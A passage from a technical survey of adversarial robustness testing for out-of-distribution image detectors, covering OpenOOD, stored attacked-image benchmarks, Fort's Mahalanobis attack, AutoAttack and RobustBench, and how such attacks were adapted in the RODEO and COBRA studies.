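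This error was in a document test, not in OpenOOD. Balachandran also developed a warning sign for it: a simple classifier trained with ID and OOD labels separates the two groups almost perfectly, while detectors fitted only to ID data do poorly. Among 24 combinations of a classifier and a standard image dataset, the sign appeared once, for a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, which Balachandran attributes to the similarity of the two datasets rather than a leak. The check used newly trained networks and did not include OpenOOD's ImageNet tests, so it supports the usual dataset pairings but does not show that all of OpenOOD is free of the error.

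### What carries over to attacked images

A test of robust detectors could reuse OpenOOD's ID and OOD datasets, separate validation images, fixed training outliers and repeated training runs, but some parts would need to change. For example, because of labelling errors, even a perfect detector would accept about 40% of SSB-hard before any attack, so counting every accepted image as a successful attack would overstate the attacker's success.

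The shared classifiers are also poorly suited to testing robustness, because most had ordinary training and offer little resistance to perturbations. Defences such as ALOE and ATD come with their own networks, so a common test would have to accept these or supply adversarially trained ones. Changing the networks could change the ranking of post-hoc detectors. Krumpl and colleagues included adversarially trained networks among the 56 they tested. Most of these were less accurate than the ordinary network, and they fell in the range where lower accuracy went with worse detection on unattacked images.

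Fixed test images do not suit a benchmark with attacks, because an attacker chooses the image after studying the detector. The most damaging version of an OOD image therefore differs between detectors. Against KNN, the attacker moves the image's features towards those of stored training images, while against MSP it is enough to make the classifier confident in any class. Zhang and colleagues warn that attacks can easily defeat existing detectors, and a high rank on their leaderboard does not show that a detector would resist them.

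## Adding ready-made adversarial images to OpenOOD

Most studies of OOD detectors include no attacks. Lorenz and colleagues tried to change this with as little extra work for developers as possible. In June 2024 (revised January 2025), they extended OpenOOD with images that already contain an adversarial perturbation, so anyone who can run the library's ordinary tests can also run an adversarial one. They published the code and said they hoped their data would become a standard benchmark, as OpenOOD had.

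Their test measures a form of unified robustness. The attacker perturbs an ID test image to make the classifier wrong, without trying to fool the detector. The detector should then flag the image. AUROC in this test is the probability that a clean ID image scores higher than an attacked one. The test doesn't use ordinary OOD images, such as pictures of apples or house numbers.

### Four attacks on the classifier

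The team ran four attacks with fixed settings on ordinary classifiers for four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and its 200-class subset. The last two columns show the attack success rates against a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

| Attack | Method | Limit on the change | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step along the sign of the gradient | 8/255 on CIFAR, 4/255 on ImageNet | 59.21% | 93.33% |
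| PGD | Many smaller steps | 8/255 on CIFAR, 4/255 on ImageNet | 99.88% | 99.97% |
| Masked PGD | PGD inside one randomly placed square | Any change within 8 × 8 pixels on CIFAR, 60 × 60 on ImageNet | 68.06% | 98.48% |
| DeepFool | Treats the border between classes as flat and moves just across it | None, but seeks the smallest ℓ2 change | 100% | 100% |

Masked PGD leaves a visible patch, while the other attacks aim for changes that people would not notice.

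Lorenz and colleagues then ran 16 post-hoc detectors on the attacked images. The AUROC values below are for five of these detectors on ImageNet-1K with the ResNet-50.

| Detector | PGD | Masked PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.12% | 10.64% | 74.42% | 63.79% |
| MSP | 4.08% | 22.21% | 70.45% | 60.76% |
| KNN | 55.74% | 48.40% | 68.43% | 58.09% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.23% | 50.99% | 73.33% | 65.11% |
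| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 89.98% | 52.93% | 49.18% |

The Mahalanobis score recognises PGD images almost perfectly but does no better than chance on DeepFool images. The energy score has the opposite pattern. Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors inadequate and credit only the two Mahalanobis detectors with partial success, against FGSM, PGD and masked PGD. Their figures don't support singling out these two for FGSM, where the energy score did better than both.

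The ranking also differs sharply from the one for unattacked images. In OpenOOD's ordinary near-OOD test on ImageNet-1K, the energy score was about 20 points ahead of the Mahalanobis score. Lorenz and colleagues see a basic conflict between handling natural changes and handling adversarial ones, since detectors rarely do well on both.

Part of the published results table is unusable. The results for a second ImageNet-1K classifier, Swin-T, are the same as those for the 200-class subset. For that subset, the FGSM and DeepFool results are also identical for all 16 detectors, so at least one of the two rows must be wrong.

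### Why the energy and Mahalanobis scores disagree

An AUROC of 0.12% means that the energy score reacts strongly to the attack but in the wrong direction, giving attacked images higher scores than almost any clean image. PGD causes this because it keeps raising the classification loss after the predicted class has changed.

A hypothetical classifier with two classes and two features shows the effect. Its logits equal its features, its class means are (10, 0) and (0, 10), and its covariance matrix is the identity. The Mahalanobis score is then the negative squared distance to the nearer mean.

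| Image | Features | Predicted class | Energy score | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image of class 1 | (9, 1) | 1 | 9.0 | −2 |
| After PGD | (−5, 25) | 2 | 25.0 | −250 |
| After DeepFool | (4.9, 5.1) | 2 | 5.7 | −48 |
| After an attack that also considers the detector | (1, 9) | 2 | 9.0 | −2 |

PGD pushes the features far past the mean of class 2. The large logit raises the energy score, so the image looks strongly ID, while the Mahalanobis score reflects the features' distance from both classes. DeepFool stops just across the border, where neither logit is high, so the energy score falls. This fits the results on CIFAR-10, where the energy score had an AUROC of 39.61% against PGD and 84.71% against DeepFool. On ImageNet-1K, the classifier has low confidence on many clean images too, which may be why images near a border are harder to distinguish there.

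The last row of the table matters most for robustness because the classifier is wrong there, yet both scores exactly match those of the clean image. None of the four attacks searches for such an input.

### Fort's attack on the Mahalanobis score

In 2022, Fort had already tested attacks that target the detector by following the gradient of the Mahalanobis score. The two experiments differ in almost every setting.

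| | Lorenz and colleagues | Fort |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K | Vision transformer for CIFAR-100 |
| Starting image | ID | OOD (CIFAR-10) |
| The attack changes | Classification loss | Mahalanobis distance |
| Radius | 4/255 | 1/255 |
| Mahalanobis AUROC | 99.95% | 41.33% |

The results are compatible because the attacks move the features in different directions. PGD on the classifier increases the distance to the class means as a side effect, and the detector detects this increase. Fort's attack is designed to reduce that distance. A high score in the first experiment therefore doesn't show that a detector can withstand Fort's attack, even at a quarter of the radius. Neither study ran both attacks on the same network, so the exact size of the difference is unknown.

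The attack also works in the other direction. Fort raised the distance of a CIFAR-100 picture of a crab from about 1,000, typical of ID images, to about 2,800, typical of OOD images.

Easier OOD data did not make detection more robust. With house numbers from SVHN as the OOD data, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell from 99.40% to 34.47%, lower than with CIFAR-10. Another detector uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, to compare the image with the names of ID and OOD classes. Its AUROC fell even further, from 94.68% to below 10%.

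Averaging the scores of two networks helped somewhat. Under attack, the networks had Mahalanobis AUROCs of 56.14% and 54.94% separately and 68.67% when their scores were averaged, even though the attacker targeted the average. With the relative Mahalanobis score, the pair reached 78.64%.

Image resolution made the largest difference. The vision transformer expects images of 384 × 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the CIFAR images before attacking them. The attacker could then change 144 times as many values (442,368 instead of 3,072). The result at the same radius of 1/255 was very different when Fort perturbed the original small images and then enlarged them.

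| Attacked image | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| 384 × 384 pixels | 41.33% | 71.84% |
| 32 × 32 pixels | 93.11% | 90.13% |

Fort concludes that the relative version is more robust, but it did slightly worse on small images. That test used only 32 images, so a gap of three points means little. The drop of more than 50 points for the ordinary Mahalanobis score is harder to dismiss. It matters for any stored set of attacked images because a file of 32 × 32 pixels cannot contain the perturbation that did the most damage in Fort's experiment.

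### The four-level roadmap

Lorenz and colleagues do not present their images as a complete test. They propose four levels of evaluation:

1. **Strong standard attacks.** Test the detector on attacks such as PGD, with settings that do not weaken them. They advise against FGSM, which they included in their own experiment, because a single step is less effective.
2. **Realistic models and data.** Go beyond a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, preferably to ImageNet-1K.
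3. **A strategy against countermeasures.** Explain how the detector would withstand an attacker who tries to get around it. Such an attacker can compute gradients through the detector, or approximate them where they are not available.
4. **Adaptive attacks.** Attack the detector until it fails, either with a method designed for it or by turning OOD images into apparent ID images, as Fort did.

Their experiment covers the first two levels. They want every new detector to go through at least the first, even if its designers aren't interested in attacks. They included the fourth for completeness from a security research standpoint, but don't consider withstanding adaptive attacks the ultimate goal of OOD detection.

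This position is defensible for a detector that has to catch unfamiliar inputs nobody designed to fool it, such as an unknown animal in front of a wildlife camera. Lorenz and colleagues also point out that attackers have eventually found a way around every kind of defence, so a strict requirement could rule out every detector. But a developer who stops at the first or second level has no basis for calling a detector robust against attackers. Lorenz and colleagues come close to this mistake when they mark the two Mahalanobis detectors as partly "adversarial robust" in their overview of methods, because the label holds only for attackers who ignore the detector.

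### What ready-made images can show

The main advantage of stored images is that they save computation. A PGD attack with 100 steps takes about 100 forward and backward passes through the network for every image, and researchers must rerun it for every detector. Testing on stored images takes only the detector's normal computation. Stored images also work for detectors whose gradients are hard to compute, and two groups cannot get different results merely because they chose different step sizes.

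They can also prove that a detector fails. The energy score's AUROC of 0.12% is enough to estimate the joint success rate, the share of images that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. Let the threshold accept 95% of clean ID images, and let $q$ be the share of attacked images that the detector flags. Every flagged image scores lower than at least 95% of the clean images, so

$$0.95\,q \;\le\; \text{AUROC} = 0.0012, \qquad q \le 0.13\%$$

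PGD fooled the classifier in 99.97% of cases. If this percentage and the AUROC refer to the same images, at least 99.8% of the attacked images were both misclassified and accepted by the detector. An attack that also targeted the detector could hardly do better, so the energy score fails on this classifier whichever attack is considered the right one.

A good result proves much less. The Mahalanobis score's 99.95% shows that one attack leaves visible traces in the features, but Fort's experiment shows that this is little evidence about other attacks. A public set of images also makes it easy to design a detector for the test. Since PGD gives almost every image an unusually high energy score, a detector that reversed the score's sign would have an AUROC of 99.88% on these images. It would be useless for ordinary OOD detection, but a rule that flags both very low and very high energy could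 do well on both tests. An attacker who knew the rule could stop earlier to evade it, at a point like (1, 9) in the example above.

Stored images are also tied to the classifier they were made for. Many may no longer fool a different network, such as those ALOE and ATD require. If the new network classifies the images correctly, the detector has no error to detect, and a low AUROC may only mean that it correctly treated them as normal. Running the attack again on the new network would use some of the computation that stored images save. The 16 detectors in the experiment were all post-hoc methods on ordinarily trained classifiers, so the results do not rank any of the defences designed for robust OOD detection.

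Lorenz and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether a perturbed ID image is still ID. They adopt Chen and colleagues' definition, which counts such an image as ID, but reward detectors for rejecting it. To justify this, they add to the definition a requirement that the classifier's attention differ between the clean and the attacked image. They measure attention with Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions on which a classification depends.

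Their measurements only partly support this criterion. DeepFool changed the predicted class every time, but the attacked images often had almost the same attention map as the originals. A shift in attention is also a property of the classifier, so it doesn't settle what a detector of unfamiliar content should do. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for treating adversarial images as OOD and instead tests whether a detector can still separate ID from OOD data under attack.

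### Other fixed sets of attacked images

Researchers in neighbouring fields have used stored attacks for longer, mostly as adversarial patches. A patch is a conspicuous pattern that covers part of a picture and can work on many different pictures. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) also stores attacks to save computation. It places already optimised patches on ImageNet photographs with random shifts and rotations, so later users can test a classifier without solving an optimisation problem. *APRICOT* (2019) is closer to real conditions, with more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, taken at different distances and angles and in different lighting. The patches were made to fool three systems that locate objects in pictures.

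*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) offers the largest of these patch collections. It applies ten styles of patch to 4,000 clean images from ImageNet and COCO, another photograph collection, giving 40,000 patched images. A further 48,000 test images have both a patch and one of three kinds of noise. The noise appears only in the test images, so a patch detector cannot learn it in advance. The design is useful for separating two difficulties, but the task is to find patches. A detector could do well by recognising the patch patterns and still accept a picture of an unknown object with an invisible perturbation.

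A closer model for robust OOD detection comes from work on AI-generated images. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) aimed the stored attacks in *RAID* at detectors, which in this case decide whether a picture is a real photograph or the output of an image generator. They started with 4,800 real and 19,200 generated pictures. For each, they searched for a perturbation that misleads seven detectors at once, by maximising their average loss:

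$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{7}\sum_{m=1}^{7} L_m(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $L_m$ is the loss of detector $m$, and $y$ is the label for whether the image is real or generated. Three attack algorithms, with radii of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, produced 216,000 attacked images.

Eddoubi and colleagues used seven detectors because a perturbation that works on several different detectors probably exploits a weakness they share, which gives it a better chance of working on one the attacker has never seen. The images reduced the performance of every detector they tested outside the original seven. To make sure the seven were accurate before attacking them, they retrained several published detectors that did badly even on the clean pictures. One detector's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, rose from 0.21 to 0.99.

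*RAID* describes its dataset as a necessary but not sufficient test of robustness. A detector that fails is not robust, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it. The same is true of the images by Lorenz and colleagues, but *RAID*'s test is stricter because its perturbations at least target detectors of the same kind as those being tested.

Researchers could build a similar dataset for OOD detection, with two complications. First, each ID dataset would need its own set of images, because whether an image is OOD depends on the training data. Detectors of AI-generated images can share one set because they all have the same task. Second, the OOD scores would need a common scale before being averaged. Energy scores are around 10 and Fort's Mahalanobis scores were in the thousands, so the energy score would have little influence on an attack against the plain average.

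Transfer may also be weaker for the defences that matter most, as it was for ATD in the tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues.

### What OpenOOD now includes

The official page of OpenOOD lists no benchmark with adversarial attacks, and Yang and colleagues had not added one by June 2026.

The library's code apparently goes further. *TriScore*, from October 2026, describes an OpenOOD interface for attacked ImageNet images and a default set of attack scripts, which it extends with AutoAttack, two of AutoAttack's components and a variant of PGD. Without these additions, its list of ten attacks contains six:

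- FGSM, PGD, masked PGD and DeepFool, the four that Lorenz and colleagues used;
- BIM, an iterative form of FGSM;
- the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small ℓ2 change.

The settings that can be compared also match, with a radius of 4/255 and a masked square of 60 × 60 pixels. This suggests that the library now includes the extension by Lorenz and colleagues, or something very close to it.

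Scripts are more flexible than stored images because a developer can run them on any classifier, but the attacked images then vary with the network and the random starting points. In either form, the attacks in this suite are based on the classifier's loss, so a researcher who wants to repeat Fort's experiment has to supply the attack on the detection score.

Adoption has been limited. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* cites Lorenz and colleagues but takes its attacks from other studies. Like *TriScore* and the sharpness-aware defence, it proposes a new detector rather than a benchmark. As of December 2026, there appears to be no later dataset or leaderboard devoted to robust OOD detection.

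## AutoAttack, RobustBench and the difficulty of applying them to a detector

Research on robust classifiers once had the same problem with incompatible attacks. Each group chose its own, and many defences failed when others attacked them. Croce and Hein traced much of this to hand-chosen settings, especially the step size of PGD. AutoAttack fixes those settings in advance, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it as the standard test. Both were built for models that choose among several classes, while a detector returns a single score.

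### The four attacks

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order. Each one gets only the images on which the earlier ones have failed.

1. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, raises the cross-entropy loss for 100 steps.
2. APGD raises a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It makes nine runs of 100 steps, each towards a different wrong class.
3. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, again with nine target classes and 100 steps per run.
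4. Square Attack submits up to 5,000 altered images to the classifier and uses only the outputs, not the gradients.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right both without an attack and under all four attacks. Like the attacked AUROC, it is an upper bound on the worst-case value.

APGD starts with a step size of twice the radius, which is large enough to cross the whole permitted range. With a budget of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

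- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the best loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size was not halved there.

After halving its step size, APGD continues from the best image it has found. The large early steps let it search the permitted range, and the smaller later ones refine the result. The user chooses only the number of steps, and AutoAttack fixes that too. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 defended classifiers. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the classifiers.

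### Why AutoAttack needs a second loss

Cross-entropy is a poor guide when a classifier is extremely confident. With $z_i$ for the logits, $p_i$ for the probabilities and $y$ for the correct class, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \text{CE}(x,y) = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

When $p_y$ is almost 1 and the other probabilities are almost 0, every term is close to zero. A developer can cause this by multiplying all logits by 100, which leaves every decision unchanged and makes the classifier no more robust. If the three highest logits were originally 10, 7 and 4, the second class then has a probability of about $e^{-300}$. Single precision rounds this to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

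The DLR loss avoids this by dividing one difference between logits by another:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ is the third highest. In the example, the loss is $-(10-7)/(10-4) = -0.5$, and it is still −0.5 after the multiplication. The loss becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest logit.

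The third logit is essential. If the denominator were the gap between the two highest logits, the loss would be exactly −1 for every correctly classified image, and its gradient would be zero. The version in AutoAttack, which aims at a particular wrong class $t$, needs a fourth logit as well:

$$\text{DLR}_t(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

AutoAttack also includes FAB and Square Attack. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, moves towards it, and repeats this from the new position. Square Attack changes randomly placed squares in the image and keeps a change if it helps the attack. It doesn't use gradients, so it can succeed where they are useless.

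### Retesting published defences

Five of the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Croce and Hein retested show the value of using four different attacks. The classifiers come from Mądry et al., Wang and Zhang, Chan et al., Pang et al., and Xiao et al. The radius was 8/255 for the first four and 0.031, which is almost the same, for the last. All figures are classification accuracies.

| Classifier | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
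|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

An attack using the cross-entropy loss almost completely fails against Pang's classifier, but one using the DLR loss succeeds on every image. FAB has no effect on Xiao's classifier, where Square Attack works best. Wang and Zhang's classifier has lower accuracy under the combined attacks than under any single one, because the attacks succeed on different images.

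Croce and Hein retested 49 classifiers that had no random components. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight. For the other one, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and far more computation.

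They also tested nine classifiers with random components, using a modified version of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients at every step. This version leaves out FAB because FAB's images lie so close to the class boundary that a small random change in the classifier can undo the attack. Accuracy was below the published figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven of them.

AutoAttack has no settings to choose, so two groups that test the same network should get the same number, apart from random variation. A defence can no longer look better because its designers happened to pick a bad step size for the attack. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

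### What RobustBench adds

Results from the same attack are comparable only if papers also use the same radius and data. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore sets fixed radii for each dataset. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the radius is 8/255 in the maximum norm or 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. On ImageNet, it is 4/255 in the maximum norm. Separate rankings cover common corruptions such as blur and noise.

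The RobustBench team runs AutoAttack itself instead of relying on the designers' figures. New entries need a public paper, and the designers have to share the trained network. RobustBench accepts results without the network only temporarily and marks them as unverified. It also offers more than 80 networks for download, so researchers can try a new attack on many defences at once.

Three kinds of classifier do not qualify:

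- those whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round the input to a few values;
- those with random components;
- those that solve an optimisation problem for every image they classify.

These properties often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and they would lift them if reliable standard attacks on such classifiers became available.

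The leaderboard also allows for attacks stronger than AutoAttack, with separate columns for the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy measured in any test. In 2021, for example, the top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% after its designers added another attack.

The accuracy of Xiao's classifier needed a much larger correction. Square Attack had lowered it by more than ten points after the gradient-based attacks had finished, which is suspicious because an attack with access to gradients should normally do better than one without. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced the accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks.

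*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, but criticises its lack of normally trained networks for comparison. The best CIFAR-10 entry from 2023 reached 71.07% at 8/255. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first on CIFAR-10 and one by Wang and colleagues ranks first on CIFAR-100. Wang's method ranks fifth on CIFAR-10.

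None of these rankings covers OOD detection, but Croce and colleagues examined it in a side experiment. They used MSP to separate CIFAR-10 from three OOD datasets, without attacking the detector. Various classifiers trained for robustness in the maximum norm did worse than an ordinary classifier. Those trained for the Euclidean norm did about as well as the ordinary one, and RATIO, which also trains on perturbed outliers, did better. A high rank on RobustBench therefore doesn't indicate good OOD detection, even when the detector isn't attacked.

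### What goes wrong with a detection score

AutoAttack needs a class label for every image, and an OOD image has none. The closest substitute is the side the image belongs to, so the loss becomes the detection score $S$ with a sign that depends on the side:

$$L(x) = s \cdot S(x), \qquad s = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } x \text{ is OOD} \\ -1 & \text{if } x \text{ is ID} \end{cases}$$

This works for APGD, but the DLR loss cannot be computed from a single number. Some detectors have several outputs. ATOM has one for each ID class and another for OOD images, so a tester could compute DLR with the OOD output as the correct class. The attack would then try to raise an ID class's output above the OOD output, which is related to raising the detection score but not the same.

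AutoAttack's rule for success is also hard to apply to a detector. With a classifier, AutoAttack can stop working on an image once it is misclassified. With a detector, success depends on a threshold, and AUROC has none. The attacker can do without one by pushing every score as far as possible, since raising the score of an OOD image can never increase AUROC. This requires running every attack to the end on every image, whereas with an ordinary classifier the first attack succeeds on nearly all images and the other three run only on the few that remain.

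Saturated scores cause a further difficulty. If an ID image's highest logit exceeds the second-highest by 20, with the rest far lower, its MSP is about $1 - 2 \times 10^{-9}$, which single precision rounds to exactly 1. An attacker who wants the detector to reject the image may then get a gradient of zero. Even when the gradient is nonzero, APGD can reduce its step size by mistake. It checks whether each step has improved the score, and if several steps in a row leave the rounded score at 1, it halves the step size as though the steps had been too large.

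A tester can avoid this by attacking a different function that ranks images in the same order. For MSP, with $k$ as the predicted class, a suitable choice is

$$\log \frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = z_k - \log \sum_{i \ne k} e^{z_i}$$

In the example, this function is about 20 and falls steadily as the gap between the logits closes. Apart from ties caused by rounding, it gives the same AUROC as MSP.

Such a substitution does not help when the score itself has steps. ROWL returns only 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Square Attack cannot use the score to guide its search either, because the score stays the same until the attack succeeds. ODIN shifts each image by the sign of a gradient before scoring it, and the derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere. An attack that differentiates through this step therefore does not account for how the adversarial perturbation changes the shift.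 Under rules like those of RobustBench, ROWL would not qualify and ODIN might not.

### Which parts of AutoAttack survive

| Part of AutoAttack | Use against a detector |
|---|---|
| APGD's step-size rule | Works on any score that changes smoothly enough |
| Cross-entropy loss | Replaced by the detection score, or by a function that ranks images in the same order |
| DLR loss | Not defined for a single score |
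| Nine target classes | Available for some scores, when the attacked image is OOD |
| FAB | Works at a fixed threshold, but is poorly suited to AUROC |
| Square Attack | Works, with the detection score in place of the classification loss |
| All attacks must fail | Replaced by the most damaging score for each image |
| Warning about Square Attack | Works, with a limit chosen for the new metric |

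Without DLR, standard AutoAttack loses 900 of the 1,000 APGD steps available for each image. It also loses the nine target classes, which send the search in nine different directions and make it less likely to get stuck.

Some detection scores allow a similar approach. An OOD image gets a high MSP if any one class has a high probability, so the attacker can try each class in turn and keep the best result. With the Mahalanobis score, the attacker can move the image's features towards each class mean in turn. This only works for OOD images, because to make the detector reject an ID image, the attacker has to keep every class probability low, or move the features away from every class mean, at the same time.

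FAB needs a boundary, and a detector has one only after the tester has set the threshold $\tau$. If the score were linear around an OOD image, the smallest change per pixel value that reaches the threshold would be

$$\frac{\tau - S(x)}{\|\nabla_x S(x)\|_1}$$

where the denominator adds up the sizes of all the gradient's entries. The SVHN image discussed earlier had an energy score of 7.11, with an assumed threshold of 9 and an assumed average gradient of 0.2 over 3,072 pixel values. The required change is $1.89 / 614.4 \approx 0.0031$, or about 0.8/255.

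This is useful for finding out how small a perturbation is enough. But FAB stops at the boundary and leaves the image with a score of about 9, even if 15 was possible within the radius. Measured by AUROC, the attack can then look much weaker than it is.

### Keeping the most damaging score

With AUROC, a tester can replace the rule that every attack must fail by keeping one score per image. For an OOD image $z$ and attacks $a_1, \dots, a_m$, this is the highest score that any of them reached:

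$$S^{*}(z) = \max\big\{S(z),\, S(a_1(z)),\, \dots,\, S(a_m(z))\big\}$$

For an ID image, it is the lowest. The unperturbed image belongs in the list because an attacker is always free to change nothing.

In the following invented example, three attacks target four OOD images. The four ID images are unattacked and score 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60.

| OOD image | No attack | APGD on the score | APGD on a second function | Square | Highest |
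|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| AUROC | 100% | 75% | 88% | 81% | 50% |

Running all three attacks and reporting the lowest AUROC would give 75%. Keeping the highest score for each image across the attacks would give 50%, with no extra computation. Averaging the three AUROC values would give 81%, which doesn't measure the detector's performance against any attacker.

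The example also shows why the attacks should not stop early. At a threshold of 0.60, the detector accepts all four ID images, and the three attacks together get all four OOD images accepted. If each attack had stopped as soon as an image's score passed the threshold, the OOD images might all have ended with scores of 0.61. The detector would still accept them all, but AUROC would be 75% instead of 50%.

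The original AutoAttack rule works almost unchanged when the metric is the share of OOD images accepted at a fixed threshold. An image is robust if every attack leaves its score below the threshold, and early stopping does not distort the metric.

### How RODEO used AutoAttack

*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with ATD, is one of the papers that adapted AutoAttack to a detector. RODEO trains on artificial outliers that resemble the ID data. An image generator makes them by shifting an ID image towards a related but different concept, such as from a screw towards a nail. RODEO then adversarially trains a classifier to put these images in an extra class. The detection score is the negative of the classifier's output for that class.

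All attacks targeted this score on both ID and OOD images. The radius was 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones. Besides AutoAttack, the team used PGD with 1,000 steps from ten random starts, and Adaptive Auto Attack (A3), a later method by Liu and colleagues that improves the choice of starting points and concentrates its steps where they are most useful. They report that they could not adapt AutoAttack's DLR attacks because a detector has fewer than the three outputs required, and they describe no replacement.

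The AUROC values below cover two tasks. In novelty detection, one class of a dataset is ID, the others are OOD, and the result is an average over all choices of the ID class.

| Task and data | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection, CIFAR-10 as ID | 93.2% | 69.5% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| OOD detection, CIFAR-100 as ID | 88.1% | 64.7% | 65.3% | 63.2% |
| Novelty detection, CIFAR-10 | 87.4% | 70.2% | 69.3% | 70.5% |
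| Novelty detection, 30 ImageNet classes | 86.1% | 73.5% | 76.8% | 72.4% |
| Novelty detection, mean of 11 datasets | 83.7% | 63.5% | 63.8% | 62.6% |

AutoAttack did less damage than PGD on five of the 11 novelty-detection datasets, which may be because the DLR attacks were missing. Without them, AutoAttack would have run only 100 APGD steps per image if its other settings were standard, compared with 10,000 steps for PGD.

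AutoAttack was much stronger than PGD against some other detectors in the same study. It lowered the score of DeepSVDD, an older method, from 22.4% to 9.7% on CIFAR-10, and that of PrincipaLS, a method meant to be robust, from 24.0% to 12.6% on pictures of industrial products. Neither the adapted AutoAttack nor long PGD is consistently stronger, so a tester who runs both should combine them image by image.

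The OOD results are averages over nine OOD datasets, although they are captioned as tests of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as the only OOD dataset, RODEO's AUROC was 75.6% without an attack and 37.8% under PGD.

The comparison with ATD is also uneven, because ATD's average of 68.4% in the detailed results leaves out CIFAR-100, the hardest dataset for both methods. Over all nine datasets, ATD averages 64.9%, so RODEO's lead is about five points instead of one. The summary table also gives ALOE an attacked AUROC of 5.0% on CIFAR-10, while the detailed table gives it 27.8%. The 5.0% figure is close to ATOM's result in the detailed table.

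For OOD detection, Mirzaei and colleagues report AutoAttack and A3 results only for RODEO. They report only PGD results for the other methods, so this part of the study does not show how the methods rank under AutoAttack.

### How COBRA used AutoAttack

*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, makes a different choice for its anomaly detector, COBRA. COBRA uses no class labels or additional data in training. It creates artificial anomalies by heavily distorting normal images, for example by cutting out a piece and pasting it elsewhere. It scores a test image by how similar its features are to those of the most similar normal training image.

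Here the team replaced AutoAttack's DLR attack with PGD. The attacks again targeted both normal and anomalous images, but with a radius of 4/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones. The team also used CAA, which *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes as an automatic method for arranging several attacks in a sequence. MVTecAD and VisA contain photographs of industrial products.

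| Dataset | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | A3 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 62.3% | 65.9% | 60.7% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.9% | 51.7% | 54.8% | 50.1% | 53.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.4% | 90.8% | 91.6% |
| ImageNet | 85.2% | 57.0% | 59.4% | 61.8% | 53.6% |
| MVTecAD | 89.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| VisA | 75.2% | 73.8% | 74.9% | 71.6% | 73.5% |

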